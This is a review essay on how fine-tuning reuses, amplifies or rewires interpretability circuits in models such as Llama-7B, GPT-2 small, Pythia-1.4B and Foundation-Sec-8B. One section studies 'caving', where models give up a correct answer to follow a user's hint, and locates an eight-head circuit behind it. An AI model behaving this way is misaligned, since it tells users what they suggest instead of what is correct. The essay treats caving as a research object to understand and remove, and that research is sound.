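Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero in all four models, so the base circuit clearly survives fine-tuning. Vicuna preserves the circuit best but is the least informative case, because its accuracy rose by only one point, leaving little improvement to explain. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points. In Goat, the original heads account for 7 of those points, since their accuracy on their own rose from 0.66 to 0.73. The other 9 points depend on heads outside the original circuit.

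When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat and FLoat, they found circuits of 175 heads. They describe each as roughly a superset of the original, but it contains only 54 of the original 72 entries, including 27 of the 40 value fetchers. Part of the difference in size comes from the procedure, which ranks heads but sets no cutoff. The researchers started from the top 200 heads in the arithmetic models but only the top 90 in Llama-7B. The lower faithfulness of the original heads is better evidence than circuit size that the added heads matter.

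The added heads do the same jobs as the old ones, so the change counts as amplification by the definition used here, although 121 new entries next to 54 old ones is close to a new circuit. In their ICLR conference abstract, Prakash and colleagues describe the models as using the same circuit. In the full paper's abstract, they write "primarily the same circuit", which fits these numbers better.

Many of the added heads were already useful in the base model. When Prakash and colleagues switched off every head in the untouched Llama-7B except the 175 in Goat's circuit, accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, about two thirds of the way to Goat's accuracy without any training. They suspect that some of the switched-off heads push the model away from the right answer. Keeping FLoat's 175 heads instead raised accuracy only to 0.69, so the effect depends on which circuit is used. Still, the Goat result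 suggests that Llama-7B's accuracy understates the ability it had before fine-tuning.

Llama-7B's accuracy is moderate, far above chance but with one question in three wrong. Fine-tuning therefore had many errors to correct, yet the fine-tuned model still uses the same method.

However, the arithmetic fine-tuning did not directly push the model to build a new box circuit. The improvement on boxes had to come through components that arithmetic also uses or affects, which makes reuse of the existing circuit the most likely outcome. Training Llama-7B on the box task itself, at a learning rate high enough to build a new circuit, would have been a harder test of whether the existing one survives.

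### Copying activations between models

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching runs one model on two inputs, but here the researcher runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same sentence x and replaces the base model's activation at some component c, z_c(x, base), with the fine-tuned model's, z_c(x, tuned). If the base model then does better, the fine-tuned activation at c carries some of the improvement. This works only if the two models encode information in compatible ways, so Llama-7B's ability to use Goat's activations is a sign that fine-tuning did not completely change the encoding.

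Copying the value fetchers' output from either fine-tuned model, Goat or FLoat, into Llama-7B raised its performance to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the position transmitters' output also improved performance substantially. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models pass along better position information and fetch a better representation of the object.

Because the value fetchers are the last step, their output already includes any improvement made earlier. Copying it would carry over the gain even if all the changed weights were in other layers, so the gain doesn't show that fine-tuning mainly changed the value fetchers. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes copying activations between models, which helps to identify where a signal flows once it has been written, from copying weights, which is meant to locate the signal's source. The gain from the position transmitters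 suggests that some of the improvement arises before the value fetchers.

The size of a change also doesn't show what kind of change it is. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a base model with 36.3% accuracy. Copying in the fine-tuned model's coordinates for a known feature, which the paper calls the Fourier plane, raised accuracy only to 37.3%. Copying in a low-dimensional part of the difference between the two models' activations raised it to 73.0%. In a related test, 16 directions recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Fine-tuning had therefore made a compact change that accounted for most of the gain, but it had not simply strengthened the known feature. Calling a small change amplification requires evidence that the existing mechanism produces the improvement.

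### A task GPT-2 small already does well

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* provides such evidence for indirect object identification, a task where the base model is much stronger. Given "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the model should continue with "Rebecca". Researchers had already mapped the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022. Some attention heads detect that Mark appears twice, and S-inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from the repeated name. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output, while negative name movers lower its score. Backup heads take over when a name mover fails.

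The study measures performance by the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) the model gives the right name as the next token minus the score it gives the repeated name. The base model averages 3.55, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the repeated one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 6,360 sentences of this type and searched for the circuit again after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the data.

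| Epochs | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Contribution of components outside the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 3.55 | – | – |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 15 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The researchers attribute the increase to three changes. First, the original heads perform their functions more strongly. For example, one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, attends less to the repeated name and writes the correct name more strongly. Second, new heads appear that perform the same functions as existing ones. Third, some backup heads become full name movers, such as head 10 in layer 10, whose direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Copying the attention patterns of the fine-tuned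 heads into the base model also improved its performance, as expected if those heads had become better at the same functions.

The new heads supply about a fifth of the circuit's logit difference after one and three epochs but less than 2% after 100 (last column of the table). The circuit grows little, from 1.92% to 2.68% of the model by the paper's sparsity measure. This is a clearer case of amplification than the box task, where heads outside the original circuit supplied more than half of the gain.

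Fine-tuning also strengthened the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer. They kept getting stronger even in long runs, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened the whole inherited mechanism, including the parts that look counterproductive. If training had rebuilt the circuit to be as good as possible, one might expect these heads to weaken.

However, the increase is weak evidence of improved ability. The base model already preferred the right name by a wide margin, and after three epochs the average odds exceed 100,000 to 1. The training objective rewards higher confidence even when the answers are already right, and the easiest way to raise confidence is to use the existing heads more strongly. The table also reports the logit difference on the fine-tuning dataset, so it doesn't show how the model would do on sentences of a different form.

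Fine-tuning on other data had a much weaker effect. GPT-2 reached 5.39 after tuning on instructions and 4.5 after tuning on mathematical text, but fell slightly to 3.46 after tuning on Wikipedia articles. Further training therefore does not always strengthen this circuit, and the gain is largest when the data directly require the task.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the circuit alone performed as well as the whole base model had. The heads attended to the same places as before, but the output of one important head roughly doubled in strength, from 17.31 to 36.72.

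### Corrupting the circuit and bringing it back

The same researchers also trained GPT-2 small on wrong answers. In one dataset, the sentence ended with the repeated name, so that Mark gave flowers to Mark. After five epochs, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers now suppressed it. In another dataset, the sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared. After three epochs, the model still slightly preferred the right name but gave several unrelated names almost the same score. The S-inhibition heads now steered attention away from both names, which left the name movers with nothing to copy. A third corruption, which replaced the second mention of the giver with a random name, had no noticeable effect.

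The paper calls the damage localized because it was mostly confined to the heads of the original circuit. Fine-tuning reversed or disabled those heads, so the old capability did not stay intact underneath, and the change isn't a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' sense. Fine-tuning can therefore concentrate its changes in a strong circuit and still damage it. In the year-prediction task, corrupted training removed most of the attention heads from the circuit, and MLP layers that had favoured later years came to favour earlier ones.

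Training the corrupted models on correct sentences restored the original mechanism and made it stronger than in the base model. Retraining took about as many epochs as the corruption had, three in one case and five in the other. Unlike Jain and colleagues' retraining experiments, this study has no control model that never had the skill, so we can't tell how much of the recovery comes from traces of the old circuit and how much from ordinary learning on easy data. The same heads returned to the same roles, which is better evidence that something persisted.

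### A circuit that follows hints

In the GPT-2 study, fine-tuning strengthened what the heads already did. Gupta and colleagues found a case where the heads appear to stay much the same and fine-tuning changes when the model uses them. They studied caving, a behaviour developers would like to remove. A model that caves answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but gives a wrong answer when the prompt also contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B." Their other hints are a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label.

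In fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, most of the answer changes caused by hints depend on a small shared circuit of eight attention heads. Resetting these heads to their outputs without the hint restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of the changed cases, pooled over the four kinds of hint. Resetting random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%.

The study also measures how strong the behaviour was before fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model caved on questions that both the base and the fine-tuned version answered correctly without a hint. Chat format adds markup that separates user and assistant turns.

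| Model | Base, plain text | Fine-tuned, plain text | Base, chat format | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

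Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B caves on three quarters of the questions in plain text but on none in chat format. Testing only chat format would therefore suggest that post-training had created the behaviour. But four of the base models, including this one, get only 11% to 16% of the questions right in chat format, which leaves few correct answers for a hint to change. In plain text, post-training significantly reduced caving in four of the six models, so these results don't fit a simple account in which post-training strengthens an already strong behaviour.

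Very little training was enough to bring the behaviour into chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA on 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint. They then tested it in chat format on questions where Meta's own fine-tuned version had caved to the hint, and it gave the hinted answer to 86% to 94% of them. Tulu-3, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. The eight heads they had found in Meta's version accounted for 54% to 73% of the changed answers in the newly tuned models. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code produced about as much caving, and the same heads accounted for 37% to 58% of it.

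To test whether the difference lay in the heads themselves, the researchers copied the base model's weights into Tulu-3 for six heads, a set that only partly overlaps with these eight. They copied only the query weights, which help determine where a head attends, and the output weights, which determine what it writes. Caving moved only from 80% to 81–82%, so those weights do not account for the difference between the base and fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning must have changed what reaches the heads. Another experiment supports this by showing that a small upstream change is enough to activate the circuit. Adding a single direction to the base model's activations in layer 12, taken from the average difference between the two models, raised caving to 87%, compared with about 18% for a random direction.

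Some developers train a model first with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The hints' effect on the model's probabilities grew from the first stage to the second in 12 of 13 comparisons. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, swapping attention patterns between the two versions of the model in six middle layers moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

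Some controls for this swap failed at first. In Tulu-3, random sets of layers that included the layer with the main head that writes the answer transferred about as much of the effect as the circuit's layers did. Gupta and colleagues then drew new sets that avoided the circuit's layers, and none of these transferred much. They also report 13 preset criteria that their results did not meet. The circuit matters much less outside multiple choice. On open-ended questions, patching it reversed 16% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

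### A detector for malicious scripts

Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found that fine-tuning kept a strong existing circuit but made the model less reliable. The study compared how well two models decide whether a script in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for administering computers, is malicious. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct was built from Llama-3.1-8B through further pretraining on cybersecurity text, followed by instruction tuning. The comparison model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned from the same base.

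Fetterman used 293 pairs of harmless and malicious scripts. Both scripts in a pair contained the same kind of suspicious command, so the command alone could not distinguish them. In Foundation-Sec, the evidence for "malicious" passes from a first-layer head to a few heads in layer 12. Patching four of the layer-12 heads removed about 81% of the model's average margin in favour of "malicious" and changed the verdict on 87 of the 293 pairs.

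The general-purpose Llama model uses the same first-layer head and also relies on layer 12, but its strongest heads there are partly different, and more heads contribute. Fetterman concludes that security training concentrated an inherited circuit rather than creating a new detector. The evidence for this is indirect because neither model is the base model. The simplest explanation for two descendants of Llama-3.1-8B sharing a circuit is that both inherited it, but Fetterman did not look for the circuit in Llama-3.1-8B itself.

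The general model was already strong, classifying 95.3% of scripts correctly on 74 matched pairs, compared with 100% for Foundation-Sec. The perfect score may partly reflect how the sample was built, since the 293-pair set kept only pairs in which the model had classified both scripts correctly. The general model's average margin in favour of "malicious" was larger, at 8.15 against 3.75 for Foundation-Sec. Fine-tuning therefore raised accuracy slightly, mostly by reducing false alarms, without increasing this margin. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, fine-tuning greatly increased the margin.

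Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts so that they looked different but did the same thing. Across 153 rewritten scripts, Foundation-Sec missed 19 and the general model missed none. In the missed cases that Fetterman analysed, the layer-12 heads still detected the malicious content, but MLP layers before layer 13 reversed the effect of that evidence. Fetterman proposes that security training taught Foundation-Sec to associate the usual spellings of certain commands with malicious scripts, and that these associations interfere when a command is written differently.

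This resembles the wrapper Jain and colleagues describe for a weakly relevant capability. The original mechanism remains, and fine-tuning has added a transformation that works on familiar inputs and fails on others. But here the transformation is applied to the target capability itself, which the general model performs well. In the letter-counting experiments, models relied on the shortcut mainly when the target capability was weak. The Foundation-Sec results suggest that fine-tuning can add a brittle transformation even when the target capability is strong. The evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the failures cluster in a few types of rewrite with four to six examples each. Changing the prompt also removed some failures and created others.

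### Why these results don't test strength

All four studies start from a task that the model can already do, because patching and ablation reveal little if the model rarely answers correctly. Fetterman also discarded pairs that the baseline got wrong. When Gupta and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned models, they counted only questions that both models answered correctly without a hint, which left few questions in chat format for several base models.

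Because of this selection, the studies cannot show whether fine-tuning reuses only strong circuits or any existing circuit, strong or weak. The box, name and script circuits should survive in either case. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing weak capabilities with a search method that can find newly built circuits. For this reason, Wang and colleagues chose tasks that the base model does badly, although it is also unclear how reliably two circuits can be compared.

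Prakash and colleagues suggest that analyzing a fine-tuned model can show how the base model would do the same task, and that this is especially useful when the base model struggles. This depends on the mechanism staying the same when the capability starts out weak. Their evidence comes from a task on which the base model's accuracy was 0.66.

The base models differed in strength, but the cases are hard to compare. Entity tracking was weaker at the start than indirect object identification and relied more on heads outside the original circuit after fine-tuning, as the claim predicts. However, the entity tracking result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic, while the indirect object identification result comes from GPT-2 small trained on the task itself. The researchers also measured strength by accuracy in one case and by logit difference in the other. Foundation-Sec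 is evidence against the claim, since its skill was strong at the start and fine-tuning still added something brittle.

The cue-following study comes closest to varying pretrained strength within a single design. Its six base models follow the hint on between 25% and 75% of questions in plain text. But each family then went through a different post-training recipe, which can matter as much as the starting point. Meta's fine-tuned model and Tulu-3 both come from Llama-3.1-8B, yet Meta's is clearly less susceptible to hints.

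The training method can also change how much of the circuit survives. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning. Where each method did best on the new task, reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit. The study found no reliable relationship under either method between how necessary a head was in the base model and how much fine-tuning changed it, with correlations of −0.125 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.022 for reinforcement learning. A head's importance is not the same as the strength of a whole capability, so strong capabilities may still survive fine-tuning better. If they do, these results suggest the reason isn't that training changes their most important heads less.

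## Tasks the base model does badly, and how far circuits can be compared

Wang and colleagues chose tasks that the base model does badly, unlike the researchers who studied boxes, names and scripts. They point out that GPT-2 already completes about 98% of indirect-object sentences correctly, and that some researchers fine-tuned on general data instead of the task they examined. Developers usually fine-tune a model on a task because the model does that task badly.

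### Maths tasks with a weak start

Wang and colleagues mainly used Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained it on five kinds of maths problem: adding and subtracting, multiplying and dividing, continuing a number sequence, finding the least common multiple of two numbers, and working out the next value of a linear function. Adding and subtracting has five versions, with numbers up to 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500. Each dataset has 2,000 to 5,000 problems. They used 80% of these for training and the rest to measure accuracy and find circuits.

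The last column of the table multiplies the number of training problems by the number of passes through them.

| Task | Base model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 | Problems seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract, up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 8,000 |
| Multiply and divide | 39.8% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 3,200 |
| Linear function | 32.0% | 100% | 98.6% | 8,000 |
| Add and subtract, up to 200 | 24.9% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 16,000 |
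| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% | 92.8% | 4,000 |
| Add and subtract, up to 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% | 80.5% | 16,000 |
| Number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 16,000 |
| Add and subtract, up to 400 | 12.2% | 75.3% | 78.2% | 16,000 |
| Add and subtract, up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% | 69.7% | 16,000 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 50 to 76 points, compared with 16 points in the box task, so a ceiling effect could not explain a small change in the circuit here.

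Wang and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to find the circuits. This method runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, such as the same sum with the plus sign changed to a minus. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the activations in the two runs by the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's loss responds to a small change in the activation. The gradient can be close to zero at one point even on an important edge, so the method averages it over five points between the two runs. The product estimates the effect of patching the edge, so the method can score every edge without patching them one at a time. Wang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 5% of edges.

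These circuits reproduced more than 80% of the full model's performance on most tasks, before and during fine-tuning. The lowest figure was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction in the base model. High faithfulness means less when the model performs a task badly, and the base model gets 82% of the sums up to 300 wrong. Its circuit may mostly describe how the model produces a plausible number after an equals sign, and only partly how it adds.

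### More change in connections than in components

Wang and colleagues repeated the search at about ten checkpoints during fine-tuning and defined a change rate:

change rate = (1/n) × Σ (edges that enter or leave the circuit between checkpoints t and t+1) / (edges in the first circuit)

The sum runs over the n steps between checkpoints, and the same formula with nodes (components) in place of edges gives the node rate. In the three tasks discussed in most detail, the edge rate was two to three times the node rate. Most edge changes happened in the middle layers, new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The circuit also changed less and less as accuracy levelled off. The pattern held for full fine-tuning, for LoRA and two other methods that train few parameters, and for two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

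Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit by reorganizing edges, whereas in the earlier studies it only added components. By the definitions used here, their result is rewiring, and it is also partial reuse because most components stay in the circuit.

Some of the gap between edges and nodes comes from how they are counted, since a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 edges in the standard version of Pythia-1.4B, which has 408 heads and MLP layers. A circuit with 5% of those edges has about ten per component on average, so many edges could change without removing any component. Nodes would look fairly stable even if fine-tuning shuffled connections at random, and Wang and colleagues do not compare their ratio with such a baseline.

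An experiment with LoRA gives better evidence that the changed edges matter. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers whose edges had changed most, then fine-tuned the base model again with a higher LoRA rank in those layers. On number sequences this version reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they picked five layers at random. The gain was smaller for sums up to 300 (82.7% against 77.5%) and tiny for multiplying and dividing (96.0% against 95.5%). On most tasks they also used a higher learning rate in the chosen layers, and they list no separate rate for the random version, so the learning rate may explain part of the gain. The experiment supports their account of where the changes happen, but it does not show that the circuit is new.

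The base model did worst on a two-step task with problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. It got 0.9% of these right, and LoRA raised this to 64.7%. Wang and colleagues compared the task's circuit with the union of the circuits for its two kinds of step, and 69 of the top 100 edges were the same. In the controls, the circuits for adding and multiplying shared 51 of their top 100 edges, and those for adding and number sequences shared 42. A very weak skill may therefore draw heavily on stronger related ones, although the overlap was only modestly higher than in the controls.

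None of these measurements tests for a wrapper. The held-out problems are of the same kind as the training problems, and Wang and colleagues did not add a spurious correlation that a shortcut could exploit. A change in edges could come from a small added step or a rebuilt calculation.

### Whether weaker tasks change more

Base accuracy on the maths tasks ranges from 9.9% to 46.9%, so they could show whether fine-tuning changes weaker skills more. Wang and colleagues do not compare each task's change rate with its base accuracy, and they show the rates only as bars in a chart, without the values. They discuss how the tasks differ in other properties of their circuits. For example, the circuits for adding and subtracting rely less on later layers than the circuits for the other four kinds of problem do.

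Exact rates would not settle the question either, because the amount of training differed between tasks. The five versions of the addition and subtraction task come closest to a controlled series, since they differ only in the size of the numbers. But the model was trained on 8,000 problems for the version it did best and 16,000 for each of the others. In the full fine-tuning runs, the learning rate also fell from 8 × 10⁻⁶ for numbers up to 100 to 4 × 10⁻⁶ for numbers up to 500. Longer training could produce more change on the versions the model did worse, and a lower learning rate could offset some of that change.

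The change rate also doesn't measure how far the final circuit is from the first one. An edge that leaves the circuit and returns at the next checkpoint counts as two changes, even though there is no net change. And the rate varies for reasons unrelated to base strength. IA3, which trains fewer parameters than LoRA, gave lower rates on the same tasks. OPT-6.7B, the largest of the three models, gave the highest rates.

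### Strong and weak starts in different studies

Wang and colleagues' own tasks leave the question open, so the argument that fine-tuning rewires weak skills depends on comparing their results with studies of strong skills. Those studies differ from theirs in much more than how well the base model does the task.

| | Entity tracking | Indirect objects | Maths tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-7B | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B |
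| Base accuracy | 66% | about 98% | 10% to 47% |
| Fine-tuning data | conversations or arithmetic | the task itself | the task itself |
| Units | attention heads | attention heads and their roles | heads, MLP layers and edges |
| Main evidence | accuracy of the original heads alone | logit difference with and without new heads | edges and nodes that change between checkpoints |

Prakash and colleagues fine-tuned on arithmetic but examined the box task, whereas Wang and colleagues examined arithmetic. Comparing Goat-7B's arithmetic circuit before and after fine-tuning would have matched Wang and colleagues' study more closely, but Prakash and colleagues did not look for that circuit.

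Whether a circuit counts as the same after fine-tuning also depends on the units compared. Prakash and colleagues compared whole heads, so they may have missed the same kind of rewiring in the box circuit. They describe a circuit that gained many heads as mostly the same, while Wang and colleagues describe one with stable nodes but changed edges as new. Some of the contrast between the two results therefore comes from how they are described.

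The indirect-object study is the better comparison because it trained the model on the task itself, and the original heads supplied almost all of the final performance. But GPT-2 small has less than a tenth of Pythia-1.4B's parameters, and larger models changed more in Wang and colleagues' results. A fair test would vary only the base accuracy.

### Locating the mechanism before training

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) come nearer to such a test in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, because they study strong and weak skills in the same model. Their aim is practical, since some fine-tuning methods train only the parts of the base model found to matter for a task, which assumes that the same parts will matter after training.

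Chen and colleagues tested this assumption in Mistral-7B on four tasks that interpretability researchers often use: identifying indirect objects, repeating an earlier pattern in the text, choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name, and completing the documentation of a Python function. They ranked the individual weight matrices inside the model's heads and MLP layers by causal effect before and after full fine-tuning, which brought accuracy to 100%. The top 50 before fine-tuning and the top 50 after it shared only 9 to 12 matrices (18% to 24%). For single neurons, the overlap was 20% to 26%.

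The base model was already good at three of these tasks (indirect objects, pronouns and documentation). The 20% overlap is weaker evidence against the amplification results than it looks, although at face value it means that fine-tuning replaced about four fifths of the important components of strong skills. The ranking covers more than 2,000 components, so two random sets of 50 would share less than 3%. In Chen and colleagues' estimates, the top 10 components also account for nearly 90% of the total effect, so the other 40 in a list of 50 have little influence and their ranks can easily change. Counting shared members gives these 40 the same weight as the top 10.

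Chen and colleagues argue that the mismatch is worse for tasks that are new to the base model, but they give no overlap figures for such tasks. Their evidence comes from training only selected neurons. Training the 20% that ranked highest in the base model brought arithmetic to 55.8%, compared with 43.8% for a random 20%. On Boolean logic, the base model's ranking did no better than random selection, with 87.5% for the top-ranked neurons and 88.3% for the random ones. Training neurons chosen from a forecast of the fine-tuned model brought arithmetic to 98.8% and logic to 98.5%.

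The forecast gives the most direct evidence about strength. Chen and colleagues first train the model briefly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. They multiply the resulting small change in the weights by a number K to estimate the weights after full training, then look for the values of K that best reproduce the top 50 of the fully fine-tuned model. For the three tasks with a strong start, the best values lay between 0 and 10. For Boolean logic and arithmetic, where accuracy began near zero, values between 10 and 80 all worked well. Chen and colleagues infer that a weak skill has an incomplete mechanism, which needs larger changes to the weights.

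This agrees with the claim under test, and it comes from one model and one procedure. But K counts multiples of a first step whose size can vary by task, so it doesn't directly measure how far the weights moved. Nor does it show whether fine-tuning rewired the circuit, extended it or built another. The reference point, a fully fine-tuned model, may also be a poor guide to what a good arithmetic mechanism looks like, because training every parameter in the neuron experiments brought arithmetic to only 15.7%.

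The starting accuracy is hard to interpret. A model that answered "True" or "False" at random would score about 50% on the logic task, so a score near zero suggests that the base model wasn't giving either answer. An unfamiliar answer format may therefore have hidden some of its skill.

### How much unrelated circuits share

An overlap of 20% or 80% between two circuits is hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits for different tasks overlap. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

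They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. Circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and by relevance patching, another scoring method, averaged only 0.23, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The choice of task also made little difference when they switched off EAP-IG circuits. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more, on average, than switching off another task's circuit.

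Much of the overlap comes from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B they make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, and 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks are MLP layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit holds about 24 of the model's 234 components, and 26 of the 234 are MLP layers, so almost every task gets nearly the same circuit.

This weakens the case for treating stable nodes in Pythia as reuse of a skill. If general-purpose MLP layers appear in every circuit, they will appear both before and after fine-tuning, even if the model's way of adding changes. Edges are more specific, but Wang and colleagues found that the circuits for adding and multiplying still shared 357 of their top 1,000 edges, and those for adding and number sequences shared 286. Overlap between the base and fine-tuned circuits is evidence of reuse only if it is clearly higher than the overlap between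 circuits for different tasks.

Circuits made of a finer unit, the single neuron, are specific to their task. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about 29 points more than switching off another task's circuit. But only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit recurred in at least half of the prompts, which leaves little of a stable circuit to compare before and after training.

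Addition is a partial exception. When Li and Subramani switched off the components in its circuit that were not in another task's, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks. Comparing circuits may therefore be more informative for Wang and colleagues' arithmetic tasks than for most others, provided the comparison leaves out the components that every task uses.

### Circuits that shrink or lose their importance

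Studies also disagree on whether fine-tuning makes circuits larger or smaller. The circuits grew in the box task and, slightly, in GPT-2 small. In *Circuit Condensation*, which covers four tasks and eight models, Senthil Kumar (2026) found that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on a task left the circuit with about half as many edges as in the base model. The circuit shrank in 24 of the 32 combinations of task and model. The studies also chose circuits differently. Senthil Kumar took the smallest one whose accuracy stayed within five points of the full model's, while Prakash and colleagues ranked heads and worked down from a chosen number.

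The overlap falls when a circuit shrinks, even if fine-tuning adds no edges. If a circuit of 400 edges loses half of them, the Jaccard index between the old and new circuits is 0.5, although every remaining edge comes from the original. This index is lower than Li and Subramani's average for the components of two different tasks. Measuring the share of the new circuit's edges that were already in the old one would avoid this problem.

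Senthil Kumar reports that share for condensation, a more extreme kind of training. Condensation repeatedly removes the weakest edges and trains a LoRA update so that the model gives the same outputs through the edges that remain. The resulting circuits were 8.1 times smaller on average than those in the untouched models. In the median case, the base model's larger circuit already contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of the edges in a random set of the same size. Training can thus concentrate a strong skill in part of its existing circuit. This may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't train the model to imitate its original outputs. Condensation also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 1.37 times its original value on a set of varied prompts.

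Further training can also make a model depend less on a circuit. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through a main training run of about 4 trillion tokens and two final phases of about 51 billion tokens each. The final phases used selected data and a falling learning rate, so they somewhat resemble fine-tuning. At each of ten checkpoints, they searched for the circuits again and measured their necessity, which is how much more accuracy the model loses without the circuit than without a random set of the same size, as a share of its normal accuracy.

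For indirect objects, necessity stayed between 50% and 70% from the first 9 billion tokens to the end of the main run. It fell to between 9% and 13% after the final phases, which were about 1% as long as the main run. The model may have spread the skill over more components, so that others could take over, or the search may have picked up less relevant ones. The drop doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

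The same experiment would have been well suited to comparing strong and weak skills, since the model was poor at addition throughout the main run and improved from 2% to 37% in the final phases. But Li and Subramani warn that necessity is hard to interpret for tasks near chance accuracy. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem only by scoring faithfulness to the model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

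### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether two different circuits imply two different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, ten other words, and then the start of the sequence again, and must supply the next word in the sequence. The researchers kept the task the same but varied the words, using four sets grouped by how often the words occur in the models' pretraining text and a fifth, mixed set. To find each circuit, they removed edges one at a time as long as the output stayed close to the full model's. They ran this search three times for each model and word set, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

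The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare words were larger, but this doesn't establish that the models handle rare words by another mechanism. Edges special to one band also helped on the others, and a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Searching again within the same band also gave different edges each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

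A skill's frequency in pretraining is one of the usual measures of its strength, and in this experiment word frequency changed the size of the circuit without detectably changing the computation. If a comparison of fine-tuned circuits found that weaker skills had larger or more changeable circuits, the circuit search alone could have produced that pattern. But the models with at least 160 million parameters all copied correctly more than 92% of the time, so the experiment doesn't cover skills as weak as Pythia's arithmetic.

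Wang and colleagues' search method, EAP-IG, also did badly in this setting. When Bayat Makou and colleagues let it keep as many edges as their own method, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, while theirs recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG ranks every edge separately, so the top edges may not join up into a working path. Wang and colleagues' circuits may be better than this, because they kept 5% of the edges, compared with about 2.6% in the matched circuits for Pythia-1.4B, and studied different tasks.

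Wang and colleagues' high faithfulness scores don't rule the problem out, because the scores depend on which edges the test keeps. A strict test keeps only the selected edges. A looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 points. A high score on the looser test would show that Wang and colleagues had found the right components, which they report as stable, but it would be much weaker evidence that they had found the right edges, which they report as changing.

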